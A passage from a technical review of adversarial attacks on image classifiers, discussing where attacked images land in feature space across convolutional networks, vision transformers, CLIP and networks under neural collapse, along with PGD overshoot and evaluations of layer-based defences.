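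These results are strong evidence of which positions an attacker can reach, but they do not show where an attack on the label goes. Sabour and colleagues checked this with an earlier attack that searches for the smallest change producing a chosen wrong label. Its images were not close to their nearest natural neighbours and fitted the local Gaussian badly. They also shared more active units with their source images. Of the units active in either image, 39% were active in both, compared with 12% after feature matching. This agrees with what Pócoš and colleagues later found for minimal-change attacks on small networks.

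Even the matched images are not at the centre of the false class, because the guide is an ordinary photograph and ordinary photographs lie some way from the class mean. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes an attack of the same kind that accepts any feature vector as its target, so an attacker can aim for the class mean itself.

The second row of the table shows that the attack brings images just as close together in a network with random weights, even though that network has learned nothing about trucks or sparrows. (With ordinary random weights, which are less evenly arranged, the remaining distance at 10/255 was 0.26.) The structure of deep networks may therefore largely explain why a tiny change in pixels can move an image to a distant point in feature space. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the attack covered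 at most a fifth of the distance, so near-linearity alone does not explain the effect.

For some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, the attack worked only with changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Reaching an arbitrary position seems easier in large photographs, where an attacker has many more pixel values to change. Sabour and colleagues suspected that network depth and the type of image also affected the results.

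### Vision transformers and image-text encoders

The networks above are all convolutional, so they build up an image's features from small local patches. Many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Attacks move features at least as much in vision transformers as in convolutional networks.

Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, repeated the feature-matching attack on two medical models, one a transformer and the other a mix of transformer and convolutional layers. They report cosine similarity (1 minus cosine distance), where 1 means the same direction. On four datasets of eye, blood-cell and skin images, the altered images had an average similarity of 0.77 to 0.93 to their targets, but only 0.20 to 0.37 to their originals. Accuracy on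 one set of eye images fell from 81% to about 5%.

The pattern that Sabour and colleagues found therefore holds in these models. We can't tell from the figures how central the altered images are, because Shams and colleagues do not give the similarity between two natural images of the same class. If that similarity were 0.95, an altered image at 0.84 would be an outlier.

The movement also builds up through the layers, as it does in convolutional networks. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) examines a vision transformer in which an attack affects few neurons in the first three layers. The effect spreads gradually through the middle layers and peaks in the last few, at 60% to 70% of neurons by the broadest count, before dropping sharply in the final layer.

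The centre of a class is harder to identify in image-text encoders. The best known is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a program compares it with texts such as "a photo of a bird" and picks the most similar. The text vector serves the same purpose as the weight vector $w_c$ in an ordinary classifier, but it is not necessarily the centre of the class.

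By that standard, attacked images land closer to the centre than natural ones do. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind, an encoder built on CLIP that also handles sound. Natural ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.29 to their own labels. Photographs attacked towards a random label reached a similarity of 0.57 to that label with a budget of 1/255, and 0.955 with a budget of 16/255.

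But natural images lie far from the text vector. A typical photograph of a bird has a similarity of 0.29 to the text "bird", which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. The attacked image has a similarity of 0.955, or about 17 degrees, so it must be at least 56 degrees from the typical photograph. The attack has moved the image deep into the region that the encoder labels "bird", beyond where photographs of birds lie.

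How far an attacked image travels depends on when the attack stops. In the same work, one attack could only query the model and stopped once the similarity was high enough to change the label. It reached a similarity of 0.26 on ImageBind, about the same as a natural photograph.

An image can score this highly without containing anything recognisable. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until CLIP's similarity score between the image and a text passed 0.6, about twice the score of a typical natural image. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, and the result was the same when the text was gibberish. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the images CLIP assigns to any one class fill so much of pixel space that every other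 image has some of them close by. Although this argument is about pixels, it implies that a high similarity to the text "bird" is poor evidence that an image's features lie among those of natural birds.

An attacked image's similarity to a target class inside one network is poor evidence that another network will assign it to that class. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) attacked CLIP towards chosen labels and tested the resulting images on a separately trained ResNet-50. Similarity to the target in CLIP rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, but the target was among the ResNet's top five predictions for at most 2% of the images, even with a very large perturbation budget of 64/255. When the attacks were made on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, similarity rose less, yet at the largest budget the target was in the ResNet's top five for 18% to 29% of the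 images. Distances measured inside the attacked encoder therefore cannot be used to rank the success of attacks on different encoders.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that attacked images occupy a region of their own. They attacked CLIP with 512 ImageNet photographs and compared each image with "a photo of a", a text that names no object. The resulting scores differed far more between attacked and natural images than did scores from a model that judged the pixels alone. They built a defence on this difference, and acknowledge that their main robustness figures do not come from a genuinely adaptive attack. The comparison does not depend on those figures, because it uses attacks on CLIP without the defence.

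Random noise can also test how deep an attacked image lies inside a false class, since noise should easily push an image just across the boundary back. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) calls attacked images in CLIP "falsely stable" because a little random noise moves their features less than it moves those of natural images. Shams and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in their medical models, where noise changed the labels of altered images more readily than those of the originals. Both findings can be right, because the first concerns how far the features move and the second concerns whether the label changes. An image that an attack has steered to one exact point may lose its false label after a fairly small displacement.

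## Attacked images that jump from one class mean to another

How central an attacked truck is among the birds depends on how widely the birds are spread, which few of the experiments so far report. The question is easier to answer in networks that have trained for a very long time. The features of all their training birds shrink almost to a single point, so one can measure how far from that point an attacked truck lands. Su and colleagues did this and found that attacked images jump close to a false class mean, though not quite onto it.

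### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered this shrinking and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. For example, the probability of "bird" for a bird image can still rise from 90% to 99.9%. Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network this way on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and the features moved towards the same geometry across these networks and datasets.

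The geometry has four properties, usually labelled NC1 to NC4. Here $\mu_c$ is the class mean over training images, $\mu_G$ is the mean over all classes, and $C$ is the number of classes.

**NC1, variability collapse.** The features of each class shrink to their mean, so the covariance within classes vanishes:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Avg}_{i,c}\left[(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top\right] \to 0$$

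**NC2, a simplex of means.** Measured from $\mu_G$, the class means all have the same length, and every pair of them forms the same angle:

$$\|\mu_c - \mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'} - \mu_G\| \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\; \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

**NC3, self-duality.** The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean:

$$\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|} \to 0$$

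**NC4, nearest class mean.** The network's answer is the class whose mean is closest:

$$\arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$$

*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a short derivation of the NC2 cosine in one of its proofs. Scale the centred means to length 1 and call them $u_1, \ldots, u_C$, with the same angle $\theta$ between every pair. They add up to zero, because they started at equal lengths and were measured from their own average. Taking the dot product of that sum with $u_1$ gives $0 = 1 + (C-1)\cos\theta$, so $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$. With three classes, the means are 120 degrees apart and form a triangle, and with four they form a tetrahedron. The angle is 96.4 degrees for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 90.6 degrees for 100 classes. A simplex with $C$ corners needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so 512 features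 can hold up to 513 classes.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the other properties. If $w_c$ is proportional to $\mu_c - \mu_G$ and the biases fit, the logit for class $c$ is, up to a constant, proportional to $(\mu_c - \mu_G) \cdot (h - \mu_G)$. The squared distance to the class mean is

$$\|h - \mu_c\|^2 = \|h - \mu_G\|^2 - 2(\mu_c - \mu_G)\cdot(h - \mu_G) + \|\mu_c - \mu_G\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class. The last is too, because the means have equal lengths. The class with the highest logit therefore has the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues found that this nearest-mean rule increasingly matches the network's predictions on test images too. The nearest mean can still be far away, as it is for a truck image that has only just crossed the boundary.

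Papyan and colleagues also argued that collapse makes networks more robust. They proved that arranging class means of limited length as a simplex makes errors least likely when small random noise is added to them. They then attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool, which looks for roughly the smallest change that flips the label. From the point where training error reached zero to the end of training, that change grew by a median of 2.5% of the image's length.

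This gain is real but small. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image by roughly 6% to 13% of its length, depending on how the pixels are scaled, and PGD at that budget still reduces a collapsed network's accuracy to zero. The theorem doesn't help much either, because it concerns small random noise in feature space, while an attacker chooses the direction and can move the features a long way.

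Complete collapse takes unusually long training, but according to *MahaVar* (2026), the same patterns appear in many kinds of network well before that. We should therefore be able to learn something about ordinary networks from results on collapsed ones.

### Where the attacked images land

Su and colleagues trained two undefended networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. During training, they repeatedly attacked the training images with 10-step PGD at 8/255, each time using the network's current weights.

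For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to the same images. The attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the noise is typically at least as large overall. The noise hardly disturbed the collapse.

When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, they no longer found tight clusters or a simplex. This would be expected if attacked images from one class, such as trucks, had scattered over several false classes, so they regrouped the images by the label the network now gave them. The mean of each new group pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the natural images in that class. They plot the angle between the two means for each class but don't list the values. As a reference for reading the plot, they give 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees), compared with 96.4 degrees between the means of different classes. The pattern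 was the same on CIFAR-100.

The attacked images line up with individual false classes, even though an untargeted attack is only designed to make "truck" less likely. In a ten-class simplex, the direction straight away from the truck mean is about 84 degrees from each of the other nine means (its cosine with each is 1/9), so an attack that only pushed features in that direction would leave them pointing at no class in particular.

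Untargeted attacks also spread images unevenly across the false classes, and with 100 classes some may get none. This distorts the measurements, because the simplex depends on classes of equal size. Su and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks to move every image of class $i$ to class $i+1$, and the last class to the first. In CIFAR-10's usual order, aeroplanes are classified as cars, cars as birds, and trucks as aeroplanes. Every attack succeeded, so each false class received the same number of images, all from a single true class.

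The means of the attacked groups were again at nearly equal angles to one another and lined up with the weight vectors of their false classes. But the means differed in length, and the features within each group stayed scattered no matter how long training continued.

Su and colleagues write in their introduction that attacked points end up "almost exactly in the target class-mean vertex" of the simplex. Their more cautious description in the results section, a "norm-imbalanced less concentrated structure" around that vertex, is better supported.

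One reason is that an angle doesn't measure length. Suppose the natural bird mean has length 1, measured from the global mean, and the mean of the attacked cars labelled "bird" is 11.4 degrees away from it. If the two means have the same length, they are 0.20 apart. If the attacked mean is one and a half times as long, they are 0.56 apart, more than a third of the distance between two class means (1.49). In a network that maps all its training images of birds to nearly one point, a mean 0.56 away would be far outside the class.

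The other reason is that these angles compare averages. Points spread evenly around a ring have their average at its centre, where there are no points. A small angle therefore shows that the average of the attacked images lies close to the direction of the bird mean, but an individual attacked car could still be far from it.

The angles show how far into the false class the attacked images go on average, which the false-class ratio $r$ of Mao and colleagues could not. The ratio could be 1 even if every attacked image sat on the side of the false class facing its true class. In the circular attack, every image labelled "bird" began as a car, so if these images had stopped on that side, their mean would lean towards the cars. The point halfway between the two class means is 48 degrees from each, but the mean of the attacked images is only around 10 degrees from the bird mean. This is far past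 the boundary, which fits with PGD continuing to raise the loss after the label flips.

The budget matters as well. At 2/255 and 4/255 the attack disturbed the simplex less, and the damage grew steadily up to 8/255.

### Training images and test images

All of these measurements use images on which the network had trained, while a real attacker would usually start from a new one. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, show that the difference is large. They measured collapse as the spread within classes divided by the spread between them:

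$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - \mu_y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_c\,\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|^2}$$

For training images, this ratio generally fell to a small value, often close to zero. For test images, with the means computed from the test set, it levelled off much higher in every combination of network and dataset tested. On CIFAR-10, the test images also failed a weaker condition, which requires only that they gather at ten points, whether or not these are the right points for their classes.

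Hui and colleagues argue that full collapse on new images is close to impossible. Training images collapse whether there are ten of them or 50,000. If new images did the same, a network trained on ten pictures would map every new image to its class mean and classify nearly perfectly. In their experiments, larger training sets made the test features cluster more tightly but the training features slightly less tightly.

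Su and colleagues got the same result for natural test images. A new image of a truck therefore starts somewhere in a cloud around the truck mean, and at best only training images literally jump from one class mean to another.

This also helps reconcile two findings that look contradictory. In Mao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network, attacked images were on average more central than ordinary members of the false class, while in Su and colleagues' networks they are more scattered than the natural images. The two studies compare attacked images with different sets of ordinary images. Su and colleagues use training birds that have collapsed almost to a point, so nearly any scatter puts an attacked image outside them. Mao and colleagues' plots use test images, which are much more spread out. The same attacked car could lie well outside the training birds and still be closer to the bird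 mean than most test birds.

### Networks trained to resist attacks

Su and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training, until the networks classified every training image correctly, attacked or not. The natural and attacked images then each collapsed into their own simplex, and the angle between matching corners shrank towards zero. The attacked images stayed somewhat more scattered around the corners. The nearest-mean rule also resisted the attacks in these networks.

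The angle between the two simplices began small because the network hardly separated the classes yet and attacks could not move features away from the class means. It grew as natural images formed clusters and attacks began to move images out of them, then shrank later in training.

The matching simplices do little to explain why these networks are robust. A collapsed network that labels an attacked truck correctly will almost inevitably place it near the truck mean, so the match largely follows from the perfect training score. It also gives no information about the attacks that succeed. On CIFAR-10 test images, these networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked images correctly, and the attacked features no longer formed a simplex. Natural test images were also further from collapse than in the undefended networks.

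A different training method separates robustness from collapse more cleanly. TRADES, introduced in 2019, trains on natural images with their labels and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output:

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot L_{KL}(f(x), f(x'))$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $L_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities for the attacked image $x'$ differ from those for the natural image $x$. The weight $\beta$ was 6. The attack used during training searches for the change that makes the two sets of probabilities differ most, without using the label as the attack in ordinary adversarial training does.

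TRADES produces robust networks, but their features did not collapse even when Su and colleagues drove both parts of the TRADES loss towards zero. Features within a class were spread about ten times as widely as under adversarial training, for both natural and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The result held for both networks, on CIFAR-100, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

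A network can therefore be robust without collapse. The undefended networks show that collapse does not guarantee robustness either, since a network can have almost perfectly compact, evenly spaced classes on its training images and still misclassify all of those images after an attack.

### What early layers do with attacked images

The results so far concern the penultimate layer, but Su and colleagues also applied the nearest-mean rule at earlier layers, using the class means of natural training images at each layer. In the early layers of the undefended networks, the rule classified about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, for training and test images alike, although the networks' final answers were wrong on essentially all of them. The collapse measures looked the same for attacked and natural images in these layers.

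In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) studied a much deeper network, a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10. They fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to the features at each layer. Attacks on the network's final output barely lowered the accuracy of most probes, and the probability of the target class rose only in the very last layers. This agrees with the neighbour counts of Pócoš and colleagues, in which attacked images kept their true-class neighbours through the early layers.

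Early layers are vulnerable too, but they survive ordinary attacks because those attacks don't target them. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked one layer's probe at a time, that probe's accuracy fell to zero, whichever layer they chose. The damage stayed mostly local, so an attack on an early layer left the late ones largely intact.

The local damage still suggests a defence, since an attacker would have to fool many layers at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built one that combines the probes' scores using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then takes the third-highest value for each class, so no single layer can decide the outcome. They also fed the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions.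 They reported that three such models combined reached about 72% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images without adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a single model built with the published code. A standard set of attacks left its accuracy at 62%. They suspected that CrossMax was hiding useful gradients from the attack, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version, and ran the resulting images through the real defence. Together with a longer run of PGD, this lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random noise lowered it to 28%, and using more steps and a different loss function lowered it to 11%.

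(An early version of this evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures here come from the corrected version.)

A year later, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, returned to undefended networks and argued that they have more robustness than researchers assume. They compared each image's features with the class means at every residual block, using cosine similarity. If the average similarity to the best-matching class was too low, they treated the image as attacked and let three middle layers vote on its class. Otherwise they kept the network's own answer. Their results for a ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 test set, under a 20-step attack at 8/255, were:

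| Accuracy (%) | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 92.2 | 4.9 |
| Same network, with middle-layer vote | 80.0 | 46.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78.5 | 50.7 |

The second row supports Su and colleagues' figure of about 40%, using a different measure of closeness and somewhat later layers. But it is weak evidence of robustness. The attack on the adversarially trained network targets the output that determines its score, while the attack on the middle-layer method targets a final output that the method mostly ignores for the images it flags. Sun and colleagues report no attack on the middle layers, and they chose the voting layers by how well each one did on attacked images. Given the results when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked individual layers and Zhang and colleagues attacked many together, an adaptive attack would probably remove most of the 46%.

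There is also evidence that the vulnerability starts in the early layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks on natural and attacked images. Retraining only the later layers did not make the networks robust. They traced the vulnerability to the layers that extract low-level features, and found that these layers' outputs differ statistically between attacked and natural images.

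This seems to contradict Su and colleagues, who call the two kinds of image indistinguishable in the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel must at least be right that the early features differ, because the later layers compute the label entirely from those features, and identical features would produce the same label. Class means and average spreads are too coarse to show this difference, which can be small and still change the label once the later layers amplify it.

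## Why the attack does not stop at the boundary

Whether an attack keeps going after the label has flipped depends on its stopping rule, and the common attacks have very different ones. Amplification in the later layers explains only how a small change in pixels can move an image far in feature space.

### When each attack stops

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) stops just past the decision boundary. It treats the network as linear around the current image, which makes every decision boundary flat, and steps to the nearest one. If the label hasn't changed, it makes a new linear approximation and steps again. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. In one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. PGD with a budget of 8/255 can change the image by roughly three to six times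 as much.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has an adjustable stopping point. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits of the changed image, $t$ is the target class and $c$ is a weight. The second term falls as the target's logit pulls ahead of the runner-up's, but only until the lead reaches the confidence setting $\kappa$. Beyond that point a larger change only adds to the first term, so the search has no reason to continue. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 in their main attacks, which leaves images just past the boundary. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a slight further change may then undo the misclassification. Higher settings generally put the images farther from the boundary, according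 to *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022).

PGD runs for a fixed number of steps, even if the label flips earlier. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary 20-step PGD with a version that stops once the label flips, using an eight-layer network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The features of the seventh layer were plotted using principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two directions in which it varies most. The attacked images of the two classes were heavily mixed after the full 20 steps but stayed mostly separate with early stopping. The plot shows only two classes in two dimensions, but the comparison isolates the effect of the steps taken after the label flips.

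In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured how far past the boundary PGD goes. They ran 20 steps at 8/255 against a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, then moved in a straight line through pixel space from each natural image to its attacked version. On average, the false class overtook the true class 43% of the way along. They also used DeepFool to measure the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction, which was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for natural ones. By this measure, the attacked images were slightly deeper inside their false class than the natural images were inside their true class.

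One reason is that every image gets the same budget. Roth and colleagues chose 8/255 because it was the smallest budget at which almost every attack succeeded. The most resistant images therefore determined the budget, and an average image crossed the boundary before half of its change had been made. These figures describe standard PGD only. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the assumption that all attacked images share the peculiarities of standard attacks, and an attack that stops early would not push images so far past the boundary.

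The label can flip early in the run. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD on 3,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. An undefended network mostly failed right after the first step, but the loss kept rising before levelling off ahead of the twentieth. The network was small and the attack's steps were large. The first step alone could change a pixel value by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of an 8/255 budget. With smaller steps, the label would probably flip later.

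One result does not fit this account. In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) plotted the penultimate features of a VGG-19 network for CIFAR-10 images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method. The attacked images gathered in a small region away from all the natural classes, rather than along the boundaries between them. However, the plot showed a single batch in two dimensions, and two-dimensional plots are a poor guide to distance. Pócoš and colleagues found that these images often keep mostly true-class neighbours, which is better evidence because they counted neighbours in the full feature space.

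Ding and colleagues also built an attack that pulls each image towards two false classes at once. Its loss is lowest when the network gives each of the two a probability of one half, which happens only on the boundary between them. In their plot, these images lay between classes, though they were also visibly distorted, so they are not attacked images in the usual sense. Where the images end up therefore depends heavily on what the attack optimises.

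### The gradient after the label flips

The cross-entropy loss for true class $y$ can be written in terms of the logits:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Its rate of change with each logit is $p_c$ for a false class $c$, and $p_y - 1$ for the true class. Each logit is $w_c \cdot h + b_c$, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the features:

$$\nabla_h L = \sum_c p_c w_c - w_y = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_c - w_y)$$

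This is the average of the class weight vectors, weighted by the network's probabilities, minus the weight vector of the true class. When the network is confident and correct, every $p_c$ in the right-hand sum is tiny and the gradient almost vanishes. Once a false class $f$ has taken nearly all the probability, the gradient is close to $w_f - w_y$, and it stays close to that vector however confident the network becomes in $f$.

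Roth and colleagues prove that $w_f - w_y$ is also the most efficient direction for an attacker who could move the features freely, because moving at right angles to it doesn't change the gap between the two logits. A real attacker can change only pixels, but PGD still moved the features much further in this direction than random noise of about the same size did.

For a targeted attack, the target class $t$ replaces $y$, so the gradient is $\sum_c p_c w_c - w_t$. The gradient is large at the start, when the target's probability is close to 0, and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

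### A truck on its way to the bird mean

Suppose that a network with ten classes has fully collapsed, so that its class means form a simplex. Measured from the global mean, each class mean is a vector $u_c$ of length 1, and any two have a cosine of $-1/9$. Let the weight vectors be $w_c = 9u_c$ with no biases. (The factor of 9 is arbitrary, but it keeps the numbers simple.) Now move a truck image in a straight line from the truck mean towards the bird mean and beyond:

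$$h(t) = u_{truck} + t\,(u_{bird} - u_{truck})$$

Here $t$ is the fraction of the way travelled. The two means are $\sqrt{2 + 2/9} = 1.49$ apart. The truck logit is $9 - 10t$, the bird logit is $10t - 1$, and the other eight logits stay at $-1$.

| Fraction $t$ | Truck logit | Bird logit | Truck loss | Gradient length, untargeted | Gradient length, targeted at bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truck mean) | 9 | −1 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 13.4 |
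| 0.5 (boundary) | 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 (bird mean) | −1 | 9 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | −6 | 14 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 0.00002 |

The untargeted attack's gradient is strongest after the attack has succeeded. Soon after the image crosses the boundary, the loss rises by about 20 per unit of $t$, and it keeps rising at that rate past the bird mean. At $t = 1.5$ the loss is twice as high as at the mean, although the image is as far from the mean as it was on the boundary. The loss therefore explains why attacked images go deep into the false class, but it does not make them stop at the centre of that class.

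Carlini and Wagner measured similar growth for a loss based on the softmax probabilities. Its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ around natural images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest attacked image, an increase of roughly half a million times.

A targeted PGD attack does not slow down near the bird mean, even though the gradient becomes very small there (last column). PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, not its size, so a gradient of 0.00002 moves the pixels as far as one of 13.4. The image stops only when the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, or when the pixels reach the edge of the budget.

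In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They created 1,000 images with a targeted sign attack much like PGD and another 1,000 with Carlini and Wagner's attack at a confidence setting of 40, running each attack for 100 steps. The network's confidence reached 100% after a few steps, but the highest logit kept rising. In one example, three altered pictures of an arctic fox were all labelled "radio" with full confidence, but their logits differed greatly.

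In the truck example, a confidence setting of 0 stops the attack at the boundary, a setting of 10 stops it at the bird mean, and a setting of 40 would take it to $t = 4$, far beyond any bird. Logits have different scales in different networks, so these numbers do not carry over to ResNet-50, but a high setting can still overshoot the class.

Ozbulak and colleagues found direct evidence of overshoot. For each class, they set a threshold above the logits of all the natural images, then looked for the highest logit an attack could produce. On average, the threshold was 74% of that maximum for MNIST, 32% for CIFAR-10 and 21% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The bird logit depends only on how far the features extend along $w_{bird}$, so these attacked images lay farther in that direction than any natural image of the class. But they were the most extreme of several hundred per class, so a typical attacked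 image need not go as far.

### What limits the overshoot

The budget is the simplest explanation for why Su and colleagues found the average attacked image close to the direction of the false class mean, if the loss does not stop it there. In the truck example, the boundary is at $t = 0.5$. If an image starts at the truck mean, moves at a steady pace and crosses the boundary 43% of the way along its path, as in Roth and colleagues' measurements, it ends at $t = 0.5/0.43$, or about 1.16. If it starts a little closer to the birds, at $t = 0.1$, it ends at about 1.03. The size of an 8/255 budget may therefore be enough to explain why an average CIFAR-10 image moves about as far as the false class mean. This is a rough estimate, since Roth and colleagues' network may not have collapsed, but they found that features move at a nearly constant rate along $w_f - w_y$.

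The measured angles fit this estimate but cannot confirm it, because the same angle can match two positions. On the line from truck to bird, an image 11.4 degrees from the direction of the bird mean could be short of the mean, at $t = 0.83$, or past it, at $t = 1.26$.

Overshoot could also explain why the larger budget left attacked images less central in Mao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. An image that passes the bird mean and keeps going moves away from it in direction as well as distance. In the truck example, the image's direction differs from the bird mean's by 11 degrees at $t = 1.26$ and by 25 degrees at $t = 2$.

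Another limit is that features in many networks can't be negative. The push along $w_f - w_y$ lowers the features that mark a truck and raises those that mark a bird. The truck features can fall only to zero, while the bird features can keep growing. An overshooting image should then end up with a feature vector that points roughly towards the birds but is unusually long, and only Euclidean distance would reveal that length.

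Curvature matters too, because the calculation above is in feature space and the attack is in pixel space. There seems to be little curvature along the attack's path up to the boundary. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from natural images to attacked ones, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). This is compatible with the poor results of Sabour and colleagues' linear approximation, which used only the gradients at the starting point and had to match thousands of features rather than raise one logit.

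In Durgule's undefended network, the gradients at successive steps pointed in moderately similar directions at first, but less so as the attack went on. When the gradient keeps changing direction, later steps partly cancel earlier ones. The loss levelled off within 20 steps, and Roth and colleagues found that their detector performed almost equally well on attacks of 10 and 1,000 steps. Both results suggest that extra steps add little once the pixels have reached their limits, but neither separates the effect of the changing gradient from the effect of those limits.

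Saturation matters mainly for targeted attacks. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that a higher confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack left a smaller gradient at the attacked image, as one would expect for the loss of the false class from the last column of the table. An untargeted attack has the opposite problem because its gradient is smallest at the start, but the sign step overcomes that too.

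### How a small change grows through the layers

Pixel changes too small to see can cause all this movement in feature space partly because their effects add up. Suppose that a neuron receives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with positive and negative weights of magnitude about 0.02. Changes of 8/255 with random signs mostly cancel out and shift the neuron's output by about 0.03. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the output shifts by 1.9, about 55 times as much. Neurons in the first layer of a real convolutional network each receive far fewer values, but the same effect can build up from layer to layer.

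Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, studied this growth in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. At each layer $l$ they measured the change in the features relative to their original size:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here $f_l$ gives the features at layer $l$. The paper describes the change as growing through the network, from negligible in the pixels to large in the top layers. This growth compounds, so if each of 20 layers increased the relative change by 30%, it would end up 190 times as large.

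Their tests of denoisers, networks that try to remove the attacker's changes from an image, show how much the direction of a change matters. Against attacks with a budget of 16, one denoiser cut the average difference between the attacked and original pixels from 0.044 to 0.016, but Inception's accuracy barely changed, from 14.4% to 13.8%. A cruder denoiser left an average difference of 0.036, yet accuracy rose to 37%. The first denoiser had presumably removed most of the change but left a remnant in the direction of the attack, which the later layers amplified. The second lost a lot of detail, which also lowered accuracy on natural images from 77% to 58%, but much of its error probably didn't affect the classification.

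*Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows the same contrast in a natural image and its attacked version, which look identical but have clearly different feature maps. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, the PGD changes moved the penultimate features much farther than random noise of similar size. How much the network amplifies a change therefore depends on its direction, and the attack uses the gradient to find a direction that is strongly amplified.

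Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019), in *MadNet*, express the limit on this growth with the Jacobian $J_l(x)$, a table of the rates at which each feature at layer $l$ responds to each pixel. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\|f_l(x+\delta) - f_l(x)\| \approx \|J_l(x)\,\delta\| \leq \|J_l(x)\| \, \|\delta\|$$

If a network has a large Jacobian, a small change in pixels can move an image a long way in feature space. The distance between the truck and bird class means is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to move a truck image into the bird class, unless one also knows how quickly the features change with the pixels.

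### Which false class an image reaches

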